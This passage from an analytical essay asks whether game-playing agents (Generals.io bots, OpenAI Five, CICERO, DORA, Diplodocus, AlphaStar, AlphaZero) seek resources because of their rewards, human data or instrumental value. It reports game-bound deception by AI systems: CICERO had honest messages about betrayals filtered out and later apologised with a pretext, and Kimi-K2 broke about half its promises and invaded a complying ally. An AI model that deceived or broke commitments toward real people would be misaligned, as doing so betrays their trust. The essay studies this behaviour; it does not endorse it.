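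Potential-based shaping changed how much the agent gathered, even though in theory it does not change the best policy. The theory describes the policy that training would eventually find, and Straka and Schmid trained for only 36 hours on a single graphics processor. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some simpler learning methods, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting with higher value estimates for states with higher potential, so it guides the agent's exploration. The agent's interest in land and castles therefore came partly from the designers' shaping, which also helped the agent win more games.

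*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a later agent trained without the hint. The researchers used no human games and rewarded the agent only for winning, the same reward DeepMind used for the later AlphaStar. A beginner almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so they first placed the two generals a few cells apart and moved them farther apart as the agent improved. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the 2025 agent 22–1, losing once because of a connection failure. It also beat the two strongest human players, 189–67 and 32–18.

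Straka and colleagues also compared the two kinds of reward in shorter runs. After 24 hours, the agents with shaped reward led by 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63% of games. Shaping seems mainly to have saved training time, and longer training would probably have corrected the reckless attacks of the 2025 agent, which had no shaped reward. The 2026 agent almost certainly had to take land to beat the best players, because land produces soldiers, but Straka and colleagues did not report how much land it held.

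### Dota with a reward only for winning

OpenAI tried something similar on a small scale. Berner and colleagues trained an agent on a win-only reward with a horizon of one hour, so a win 33 minutes away kept 58% of its value. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where random play rates 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of the time. A hand-written bot that could beat beginners but not experienced amateurs had a rating of about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG had 254.

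In OpenAI's other small runs, agents with the shaped reward reached 175, compared with 155 for the win-only agent. This is a fairer measure of the benefit of shaping than the gap with OpenAI Five, which reached 254 but trained for far longer and on far more computers. The win-only agent also needed many more games to reach a given level.

The agent played the beginning of the game less effectively than agents trained with shaped rewards, but it learned to coordinate fights toward the end. This is expected if gold is useful mainly as a means to winning. Fights near the end often decide the game within minutes, so an agent can easily connect them to the result. A last hit in the third minute has a small benefit that shows up only after thousands of other actions. Berner and colleagues didn't report how much gold the agent collected, so how well it had learned to farm isn't clear.

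OpenAI had already seen a similar outcome in 2018, when it trained an agent for one-against-one Dota on wins and losses alone. Training was about ten times slower, and the agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level, compared with 90 for its best one-against-one bot. These ratings are for a different form of the game, so they aren't comparable with the others. Both runs show that agents can learn to play Dota competently without a reward for gold.

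### From fighting to farming

OpenAI Five's agents were rewarded for collecting gold, but at one stage of development all five heroes crowded into a single lane and fought whoever came. Berner and colleagues thought the agents were stuck in this strategy because it brought more reward in the short run, even though it left the gold and experience in the other lanes uncollected. They began assigning heroes to lanes at random in training and penalized them 0.15 for every second they strayed, equal to the reward for collecting 25 gold. In a later test, the penalty made little difference, so the agents would probably have learned to spread out without it.

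Early versions also preferred large group fights to building up resources for later. They could win in under 20 minutes if a fight went well, but they fell behind and had no way to recover if the enemy avoided fights. Some of these losses took more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights and pressed hard when they were ahead, but they avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

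An agent that only maximized gold would have no obvious reason to make this distinction, since a gold piece earns the same reward whether its team is ahead or behind. The change therefore suggests that the agents had learned to use gold as a means of winning. However, the other entries in the reward table could have produced the same habit. A team that is behind tends to lose fights, and its heroes then lose reward for dying and for the gold their opponents collect, so farming is the best way left to earn reward. Researchers could test between the two explanations by training an agent rewarded only for winning to a similar level and checking whether it also farms more when behind.

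The same difficulty affects OpenAI's observations about territory. In 2018, OpenAI noted that the agents often gave up gold from farming to group up and attack towers, and took this as a sign that they were planning far ahead. But if the reward was then close to its final form, an outer tower was worth as much to the team as 1,875 gold. The agents were giving up one reward for another, often larger one, and didn't have to plan as far ahead as the end of the game to benefit.

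OpenAI also saw the agents repeatedly give up their own safe lane, where a team can farm with the least danger, to control the enemy's. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said he had learned it after eight years of play. The agents were giving up territory for other territory that mattered more. This fits the reward, because gold that the enemy fails to collect counts as much as gold that the team collects.

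### Who got the gold, and how they spent it

Accounts differ on how OpenAI Five divided its gold. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the agents gave their supports unusually large amounts of early gold and experience, which let the team reach full strength in fights sooner. Berner and colleagues, reviewing all of training, write that the agents came to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as people do. But in an analysis published three days after the match against OG, the statistics site Dotabuff (2019) found that gold and levels were spread much more evenly across OpenAI's heroes than is usual in human teams. The total was also generally higher than the human team's.

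These accounts may be compatible, since Berner and colleagues seem to be comparing the agents with their own earlier versions, while Dotabuff compares them with people. Team spirit (τ) could explain part of the pattern. Early in training, when τ was low, a support earned much more reward by taking gold itself than by leaving it to a teammate. Once τ reached 1, all five heroes shared the reward for gold equally, so the agents could gain by moving gold to the heroes that would use it best. The even spread in 2019 might be left over from early training, or it might be a good way to play with five heroes that fight together so often.

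The agents had little control over how to spend gold, because OpenAI wrote a script that bought items for each hero from a fixed list. During training, the script changed some items at random so that the agents would encounter different equipment. It drew these changes from the items that people usually buy, which was the system's only use of data from human games. OpenAI Five learned to collect gold without having to learn what to buy, whereas AlphaStar had to decide when to spend minerals on workers, soldiers or bases.

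OpenAI Five collected more resources than its human opponents but kept less in reserve, which was one of the clearest differences between them. People tend to save consumable items, such as healing potions, in case they need them more later, while OpenAI Five used them more readily. The script may partly explain this. For much of the game, it bought a replacement whenever a hero used an item up, and the agents lost no reward when gold was spent, so they had little reason to save items. But they were just as quick to use powerful abilities that take a long time to recharge, which no script could replace. Discounting may have encouraged this.

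## Diplomacy: CICERO and supply centers that are both means and score

In Diplomacy, supply centers are both the main resource and the score, unlike minerals in StarCraft II or gold in Dota 2, which have no value once the game ends. Players need supply centers to maintain armies and fleets, use those units to capture more centers, and win by holding enough of them. Meta's program CICERO could therefore capture a center for the extra unit, for the points, or for both.

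### How centers turn into units

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers. Russia starts with four centers and every other power with three, leaving 12 unowned.

Players move twice a year, in spring and in fall. Before each move, they talk privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so a lone unit can't push out a lone defender, but an attacker with one supporter can. To advance, a player needs either more units in the right place or another player's help. Much of the talk is about that help, but agreements aren't binding.

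Players gain a new center if one of their units is there at the end of a fall turn. They keep it after the unit leaves, until another power's unit occupies it in a later fall. According to *SPIN-Bench*, a 2025 test of planning and social reasoning in language models, players with more units than centers must disband the excess, and players with more centers than units can build new ones. They can build only in their home centers, the ones they started with, and only if those centers are empty and still under their control. Players who have lost every home center can fight on but can't build until they retake one.

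### Scoring by squares

A player who reaches 18 centers wins outright, but most games end before anyone does. CICERO's games stopped at the end of 1908. As Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that introduced CICERO, each player then received a share of the score in proportion to the square of their centers. A player with c centers scores

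c² / (sum of every player's squared centers)

If four players are left, with 10, 9, 8 and 7 centers, the squares of these counts add up to 294, so the leader scores 100/294, or 34.0%. The table shows how that score changes when one center changes hands.

| Change | New holdings | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 34.0% |
| Leader takes one from the 9-center rival | 11, 8, 8, 7 | 40.6% |
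| Leader takes one from the 7-center rival | 11, 9, 8, 6 | 40.1% |
| Leader loses one to the 9-center rival | 9, 10, 8, 7 | 27.6% |
| 9-center rival takes one from the 7-center rival | 10, 10, 8, 6 | 33.3% |
| 7-center rival takes one from the 9-center rival | 10, 8, 8, 8 | 34.2% |

Taking a center from the stronger rival is slightly better, because cutting a rival from 9 centers to 8 removes 17 from the sum of squares, while cutting one from 7 to 6 removes only 13. The difference is half a percentage point, so the leader should usually take whichever center is easier to get.

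Once a player reaches 18 centers, sum-of-squares scoring no longer applies, and the winner gets 100% while everyone else gets nothing. Suppose four players hold 17, 6, 6 and 5 centers, which gives the leader 74.9%. If the leader takes a center from one of the 6-center players, its score rises to 100%, rather than the 79.0% that sum-of-squares scoring would give. The weakest player's score would drop from 6.5% to zero. If the only way to stop the win is to let an ally take one of its five centers, the weakest player should allow it, because it would still have 4.1% with holdings of 17, 7, 6 and 4. Even a player interested only in its score can therefore have good reason to give up a center.

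The earlier a center is captured, the more it is worth as a means. A center captured in the fall of 1901 can support a new unit for 14 more turns. A center captured in the fall of 1908 adds only to the score, because the game ends before a new unit could move. Captures on the last turn therefore show only that a program is playing for points, as collecting coins does in the version of Raid where the player with more coins wins. Early captures are more informative, but they also add to the score if the player keeps the centers.

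### How CICERO chooses its orders

CICERO's training reward depended on the final score, with no bonus for capturing centers along the way. This resembles the reward for winning or losing used in the later version of AlphaStar, except that CICERO's final score was calculated from the centers players held.

CICERO's value function takes in the position and owner of every unit, the owner of every center, recent orders and the year. From these it predicts the final scores of all seven players, which add up to 100%. A center captured in 1903 affects CICERO's choices only through this prediction. The value function learned by self-play, with much the same kind of updates as the one for Raid.

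On each turn, CICERO predicts what every player is likely to do, based on the board and its conversations with them. It narrows each player's options to 35 sets of orders, then adjusts its predictions by assuming that players favor orders that improve their own expected scores. For each of its own possible sets of orders, it simulates the boards that could result, given the orders it expects from everyone else, and rates them with the value function. It picks the orders with the highest average rating, with a small bonus for orders that people would be likely to give. The simulation covers only the current turn, so only the value function accounts for longer-term benefits.

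This procedure can lead a program to decline a center even when only centers count. Suppose it is the last turn of 1908 and CICERO is the 10-center leader from the table. It can attack one of the 9-center rival's centers only by leaving one of its own undefended. If the rival's unit moves away, CICERO gains a center and scores 40.6%. If the rival attacks, CICERO loses a center and scores 27.6%. If CICERO stays put, it scores 34.0%.

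If CICERO predicts a 60% chance that the rival will move away, attacking is worth 35.4% on average, so it should attack. If a conversation lowers the predicted chance to 40%, attacking is worth only 32.8%, and CICERO should stay where it is.

### Forty games against people

Meta entered CICERO in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, couldn't see one another's usernames, and didn't know that a program was taking part. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that CICERO's mean score over 40 games was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the opponents' average is the remaining 74.2% divided by six. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

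CICERO played at a strong human level, but not a superhuman one. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The one player ranked above it in that group averaged 35% over 11 games. CICERO also won a 21-participant tournament within the league.

### Turning down a center

In the most detailed published example of CICERO's restraint, it plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. CICERO has just offered to end the fight so that England can focus on Russia and CICERO on Italy. Bakhtin and colleagues show what CICERO plans to do after each of three replies from England.

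If England agrees, CICERO estimates an 85% probability that England will withdraw. It moves its fleet back to the North Atlantic and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, CICERO estimates about a 90% probability that England will attack, so it keeps its armies on the coast and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh, one of England's home centers.

In the third case, England agrees on the condition that CICERO move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, both supply centers. CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

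CICERO was thus willing to give up an attack on a center in return for peace, but not to leave two of its own centers open because of a promise. Both decisions make sense for a program that maximizes its expected final score. Ending the fight frees its units to gain more elsewhere, while an empty Kiel or Holland would be easy to capture.

In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO was again playing France, and both it and Turkey wanted Tunis. CICERO twice refused to give it up and suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey objected that these were impossible targets, CICERO described a series of fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey agreed.

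CICERO gave up little by making this offer. In the table above, capturing a center raises the leader's score by more than six points, while a center that passes between two rivals changes it by less than one. A stronger Turkey might become dangerous later, but CICERO kept the center it wanted in exchange for advice about other players' centers.

CICERO also helped other players advance, ordering its units to support their moves an average of 4.1 times per game in the league, compared with 4.8 for human players. A unit giving support can't capture anything that turn, though often it would have had nothing to capture.

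CICERO was not good at passing up a center now to keep an ally's trust for later. Bakhtin and colleagues say that it considered conversations only in terms of the current turn's orders, and did not model how its messages might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The value function's input excludes conversations but includes recent orders, so it may have learned that players who have just been attacked tend to strike back.

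CICERO's relative honesty didn't hold it back much either. Its messages were meant to match its plans, so it mostly promised what it was already going to do. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behavior, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, describes what happened when CICERO planned to betray someone. It drafted honest messages, a filter rejected them because sending them would hurt its position, and the other player heard nothing. Afterward, CICERO often apologized for not seeing the player's message in time, and players often forgave it.

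Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on CICERO, calls it "ruthless" and patient in remarks collected in *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, an online summary of the project.

Diplodocus, another Meta program, sacrificed territory more dramatically. It plays a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Zijlstra recalls that it often left areas that people consider vital and pushed into ones easier to defend. In one game as England, it abandoned its entire homeland, but later fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position.

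In this case, a center's roles as a means and as score are unusually easy to tell apart. A player who loses three home centers and captures three others has the same score and can keep the same number of units, but can't replace lost units or build new ones after capturing more centers. Diplodocus gave up the centers that were most useful as a means, at least for a while, in return for a safer position. The story is one expert's memory of one game, but it suggests that the program wasn't simply holding on to whatever it had.

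Nobody seems to have counted how often CICERO passed up a center it could have taken. Meta released the code and models, so researchers could do this, and they could also test the value function directly. For example, they could change the recorded owner of one center without moving any units and measure how much the predicted scores change. Late in 1908, the change should reflect little more than the center's direct contribution to the score. If the change were much larger in a similar position from 1902, the difference would be a rough measure of what the center is worth as a means.

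### Where CICERO's centers come from

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games to find out whether CICERO succeeds through negotiation or its choice of orders. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they were facing a program, and copies of CICERO filled the other places. The table shows the average number of centers held at the end.

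| Power | Human players | CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

CICERO held more centers on average than people did with every power, although the gap was small for Italy and France. Some of these averages come from very few games, since people played England only five times.

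Copies of CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. They filled 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games even if they had been no better than the people. Twenty wins is clearly better than that, but it doesn't show that CICERO could beat the best human players, and one person in the 2022 league had a higher average than CICERO. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the wins as a strong sign of superhuman strategy.

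The study makes a better case that CICERO's strength comes from its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies that exchanged messages about moves ended with only 0.2 more centers than copies that sent random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

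CICERO was also less persuasive than people. When it suggested a move that a human player hadn't planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when another person made the suggestion. CICERO broke fewer commitments. By an automatic count, 0.76% of its messages to people contained a commitment that it then broke, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. The count is rough because only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real. People still suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected one another.

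CICERO got some help from other players by talking to them in the 2022 league. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with the orders it would have given before any talks that turn. The number of supported moves it successfully coordinated with another player rose from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, while human players managed 3.5. CICERO seems to have gained most of its territory by predicting other players' orders and responding well to them, with some help from allies.

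### Language models at the board

CICERO was built for Diplomacy, as were later programs such as *DipLLM* (2025), a language model with extra training on the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) instead tested general-purpose language models, which played from a written description of the board. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small model, and no game ran past the in-game year 1925.

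Duffy and colleagues scored a model by adding the years it survived, the centers it held and a bonus for winning early. If the years count from 1900, as the results imply, a model playing France that reaches 1925 with ten centers and no win scores 35. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1, and the smallest model, Gemma-3-12B, came last with 29.4.

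These scores don't convert directly into centers, because an early win also raises them. But if Gemma survived every game without winning, it averaged 4.4 centers, only 1.4 more than France starts with.

The results are weak evidence that language models seek territory of their own accord, since Duffy and colleagues told the models to seek it. In the standard instructions, they defined the goal as world domination through control of 18 centers and advised the models to "expand aggressively".

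Even so, some models were surprisingly passive. Mistral-Small originally gave hold orders, which keep a unit in place, 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues suspect that models had seen little about Diplomacy strategy in training. They wrote increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which compared the units to conquistadors and required the model to list the centers it would capture. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 24.1%. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small, playing France, captured nearly twice as many centers as before and won nine games out of ten instead of three. The wording of a prompt can evidently change how much territory a model takes, even when the rules and the goal stay the same.

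Alliances may have held o3 back. It stayed on good terms with other players even when it had a large army, and Duffy and colleagues wondered whether this made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. When they had o3 and Kimi-K2 play again without conversation, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1 points. This fits their explanation, but the lead could also have grown because Kimi-K2 depends more on negotiation. Counting how often each model could have taken an ally's center, and how often it did, would test this more directly.

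By an automated count, Kimi-K2 broke 51.2% of its promises, compared with 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game as France, it threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew its armies, then invaded even though Italy did everything it asked.

Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in a game as Turkey against o3, which played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople, one of Turkey's three home centers, in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 gave it up despite having a reasonable chance of defending it. Unlike CICERO's decision to call off the attack on Edinburgh, this concession made Kimi-K2's position much weaker. Russia took Constantinople, moved on to Ankara, and captured Turkey's last center in the fall of 1905.

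## How much of the behavior was copied from human players

AlphaStar and CICERO learned partly from records of human games, so they may take bases and supply centers only because people do, like the copy that hoarded coins in Raid. Instrumental convergence is meant to hold even for agents with no human habits, and these two programs alone can't show how such agents would behave.

The players in the records were mostly trying to win, so even if AlphaStar copied its economy from them, that would suggest an economy is useful in StarCraft. It would not show whether a program that had never seen a human game would build one.

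### What AlphaStar took from people

Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of Blizzard's rankings. For each race, they trained a network to predict the player's next action, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. On average, the resulting agents ranked above 84% of human players before receiving any reward for winning.

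Reinforcement learning then started from these imitation agents, with a KL penalty that pulled AlphaStar's action probabilities toward theirs. The league's exploiters were also reset to imitation agents from time to time, which brought human habits back into the league. If AlphaStar built spare workers because its opponents raided it, some of that raiding may have come from human games.

AlphaStar earned extra reward for matching a statistic called z, which summarized a human game picked from the records. One part of z listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order. The other listed the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. A closer match earned more reward, although each part of the reward applied only a quarter of the time.

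Workers and Nexuses both seem to count toward z, since a worker is a unit and a Nexus is a building, although the definition doesn't mention either by name. The first 20 items will often include a second base, so z may well have influenced when AlphaStar expanded. It explains the surplus of workers much less well. AlphaStar's reward for the second list depended on the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ. If an entry records only whether a type of unit appeared, the entry for workers will match in practically every game. If the entries are counts, as Liu describes them, eight surplus workers reduce the reward no more than one does. Either way, AlphaStar got no extra reward from z for building more workers than the person it was following.

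Liu complains more broadly that z and the KL penalty pushed AlphaStar to imitate people when it could have been exploring new tactics. But Vinyals and colleagues trained the agents without z part of the time, and the agents that played on Blizzard's server were free to choose their own strategy.

### StarCraft without the human games

To find out how much the human games mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents that used them to different degrees. The table shows the agents' Elo ratings, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0.

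| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 |

StarCraft's built-in bot is rated 418 on its "very easy" setting and 603 on "elite". The agent that used no human games was rated closer to a bot that does nothing than to the very easy bot.

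Training that started from imitation, but had no penalty for departing from human play, added only 84 points to the score of imitation alone. Adding that penalty, a KL term, raised the score by another 380. This makes copying a more serious problem, because the penalty kept AlphaStar near human play until the end of training, while a starting point alone can be overwritten.

These experiments were much smaller than AlphaStar's real training. They used one map and only Protoss against Protoss, left out the exploiters, and stopped after 10 billion steps, about a tenth or less of what each agent trained on in the full 44 days. With more training or a better method, the agent trained without human games might have learned to play. Straka and colleagues overcame a similar problem in Generals.io by placing the two generals close together at first.

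Human games could have made it feasible for AlphaStar to learn StarCraft at all, and they could also be the reason it gathers so much. The ratings are good evidence that human games made learning feasible, at least with this method and this amount of training. But the ratings measure only strength, so they provide almost no evidence about why AlphaStar gathers so much. An agent rated 149 probably has a poor economy, but it is bad at everything else too. A useful comparison would need an agent that plays StarCraft well without having seen people play.

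Such an agent is hard to train because StarCraft offers so many possible actions. Liu considers the simple task of building as large an economy as possible at the start of a game as Protoss. He counts about 17 million possible actions with the interface that AlphaStar used, and about 35 quadrillion with a simulated mouse and screen. Designers can cut the number to three by writing macro-actions, which are ready-made commands to build a worker, build a Pylon (a supply building) or do nothing.

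Several earlier programs learned the full game of StarCraft with macro-actions of this kind. Even if they never used a recorded game, they are a weak test of whether resource acquisition depends on human input. When building a worker is one of only three options, the designers have already built in a good deal of knowledge about what matters in the game.

### How closely CICERO follows people

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report that CICERO learned how people play from 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy. Meta used these games to train an imitation policy h that predicts what a person would do. CICERO then used a planning method called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people do. As with the KL penalty in Raid, the player chooses each action a with probability proportional to h(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), but here Q(a) is the expected score after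 that action. The larger λ is, the closer the player stays to human play.

Each player's expected score depends on what the others do, so piKL works in rounds. In each round, it scores every player's options against the orders it has drawn for the others so far, uses those scores to adjust the human probabilities, and draws new orders. CICERO ran 256 rounds with each of the other players and used the average as its prediction.

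In the earlier example from the last turn of 1908, CICERO's expected score is 32.8% if it attacks a center and 34.0% if it stays put. The table shows how often a player who follows the formula would attack if people in this position still attacked 80% of the time.

| λ | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 79% |
| 0.03 | 73% |
| 0.003 | 7% |

With λ at 0.3, the player does almost exactly what people do, and the 1.2 points it gives up have little effect on its choice. With λ at 0.003, it mostly ignores what people do and makes the better choice.

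Brown and colleagues used all of these settings in different parts of the system. When CICERO predicted other players' orders, λ ranged from 0.001 to 0.3. When it chose its own orders, λ was 0.003, and it took the option with the highest value of Q(a) + λ ln h(a). In the example, people attack four times as often as they stay, so attacking gets a bonus of 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.4 percentage points. That is less than the 1.2 points CICERO would lose by attacking, so it stays. At this stage, human habits could change CICERO's choice only when the options had nearly equal values.

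Human play had more influence earlier in the process. The imitation policy proposed half of the initial options, then ranked all of them to decide which 35 CICERO would consider. CICERO's value function came from self-play with λ at 0.03, where the player in the example still attacks 73% of the time. The value function therefore learned what a center is worth when everyone plays roughly as people do. If people fight especially hard over centers, that will affect CICERO's estimates even when it isn't copying anyone's orders.

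### CICERO against a pure imitator

Brown and colleagues compared CICERO with an agent that only imitated highly rated players. In 280 games against six copies of the imitation agent, CICERO scored 32.0%, whereas a player of equal strength would average 14.3%. One imitation agent playing against six copies of CICERO scored 4.5%.

However, the 32.0% score depends heavily on conversation. A silent version of CICERO scored 13.7% against the same opponents, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4%. In human games, players who exchange a lot of friendly messages also tend to treat each other well. The imitation agents learned this pattern, so a program could get better treatment from them just by sending more messages.

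The games against six CICEROs are a better measure, because sending more messages barely helped there. Brown and colleagues gave one CICERO agent a value function trained only on human games instead of its usual one. It scored 8.2%, compared with 4.5% for pure imitation and 14.3% for an ordinary CICERO. Planning with values learned from people therefore accounted for a little over a third of the difference between pure imitation and ordinary CICERO, and self-play accounted for the rest. Against six imitation agents, the same change lowered CICERO's score from 32.0% to 25.8%.

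CICERO clearly does more than copy the people it learned from. Its score comes from supply centers, so it must have become better at getting and keeping them than a copy would be. The results don't show that it cares more about centers than people do, because an agent that cared about them equally and was better at capturing them would have done just as well.

Pure imitation can also make an agent give up territory for no good reason. In one position, an imitation agent playing England had a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Russia, which wanted the army elsewhere, then thanked England for agreeing to send it to Belgium, though England had not agreed to this. After that message, the agent had an 85% chance of sending the army to Belgium. In human games, people usually send such a message only after a real agreement, so the agent behaved as if there had been one.

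### Diplomacy agents that never saw a human game

Diplomacy provides the comparison that StarCraft lacks. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play the version of the game without conversation. DORA began with random networks and learned entirely by self-play, with no human games or shaped reward.

A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA had to find good ones without human examples. It took a set that looked promising, picked a location on the map, and tried new orders for the units around it. If a change gave a clearly better result against the orders it predicted for its opponents, DORA added the new set to its options.

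The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player variant, in which France and Austria fight over the whole map and a player still needs 18 centers to win. They invited several of the variant's top players and let them practice against DORA beforehand. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is much harder to play. Austria starts with three centers, so DORA had learned to take at least 15 more without seeing any human games.

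With seven players, the results depended on who the others were. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. Bakhtin and colleagues used two programs trained on human games for comparison. The first was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) had trained on more than 150,000 human games in their paper *No Press Diplomacy*. The version tested here only imitates human play. The second, SearchBot, adds planning to a similar imitation policy.

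| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

An outsider playing against six copies of DORA ended up with almost nothing. Another DORA, trained in the same way from a different random start, did only slightly better. The researchers think that each training run settles on its own conventions. For example, when two players attack a region together, it often doesn't matter whose unit moves and whose supports, but the attack fails if each player expects the other to move. Copies of the same agent follow the same convention, which an outsider may not share.

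### DORA among people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament in which 62 people played against programs, including a retrained DORA. Each game had six human players and one program, and the people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. DORA had an average score of 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. Two versions of Diplodocus, which were trained with a KL penalty for departing from human play, had average scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third.

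DORA's human opponents averaged 14.5%, so DORA's share of the score was nearly as large as theirs. The scores don't measure how often an agent took a center when it could, but three expert players who reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which commented on DORA's aggression. One wrote that it kept picking fights in places where it shouldn't have been. Another noticed "a habit of attacking too many people at once", apparently without expecting them to retaliate. As France, DORA attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally.

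DORA trained without human games, yet the experts thought it was, if anything, greedier for centers than human players. This suggests that it did not copy the behavior from people. However, each expert reviewed only seven games per agent, and failed attacks tend to look greedier in hindsight than successful ones. Still, the experts' comments suggest that human data taught the other agents some restraint. One expert praised the more heavily penalized version of Diplodocus for sparing weak allies whose centers it could easily have taken, but thought it fought too many players at once in other games.

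BRBot, another program in the tournament, trained against opponents that imitated people, but no KL penalty pushed its own policy to imitate them. It averaged 23%, ten points more than DORA, a gap of about two standard errors. One expert found that it clearly saw and took opportunities to advance, sometimes at the cost of its overall position. Much of the value of human data in Diplomacy therefore seems to come from helping an agent predict the other players, which it can do without adopting their habits.

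Simply starting from human play contributed much less, as in StarCraft. The 2022 study included an agent that first learned to imitate human players and then trained by self-play with no penalty. Against a mixed group of other programs, it scored 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for Diplodocus. Its predictions of human moves got worse as training went on, as DORA's did.

Even Diplodocus sometimes took territory in ways it is unlikely to have learned from human games. In one game as Austria, it moved into Scandinavia, on the far side of the map, to take the last supply centers it needed to reach 18. The expert who described this remarked that there can't have been much training data for it.

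These agents make it unlikely that Diplomacy programs pursue centers because of human game records. But centers are also the score, so any agent that learns to play for the score will pursue them. Minerals in StarCraft are a better test of instrumental value, but the question remains open there because AlphaStar stayed close to human play throughout its training. OpenAI Five learned to farm without imitating anyone, but its reward included gold. AlphaZero also learned chess from self-play alone, was rewarded only for the game's result, and researchers have measured the values it assigns to the pieces.

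## Chess: AlphaZero's piece values and sacrifices

A chess player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that it has no escape. Material, the pieces a player still has, doesn't count toward the result. It is a means to winning, like coins in the original version of Raid. Players usually measure material in pawns, with a knight or bishop worth about three, a rook five and a queen nine. DeepMind gave AlphaZero none of these numbers, no human games, and no reward for capturing pieces. AlphaZero still learned to value the pieces in nearly the usual proportions, but it gave pieces away in some of its best-known games.

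### Learning from results alone

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and a neural network with random parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, 2018). For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move and a value v between −1 and 1. This value is an estimate of the reward at the end of the game, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

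Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, adding one new position at a time. It favors moves that the network considers likely, that have led to high values so far, and that it hasn't yet examined much. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the game's result, p(a) is the probability the network gave move a, and π(a) is the share of the search spent on that move. The first term pulls the network's value for each position toward the game's result, and the second makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search preferred. The full formula has another term, which keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

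Suppose that players who are a queen ahead in a certain kind of position win 90% of the time and lose 10%. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, their average result is 0.8, which is also the v that minimizes the average of (z − v)². The search then steers toward such positions, as Red's policy did toward positions with more coins.

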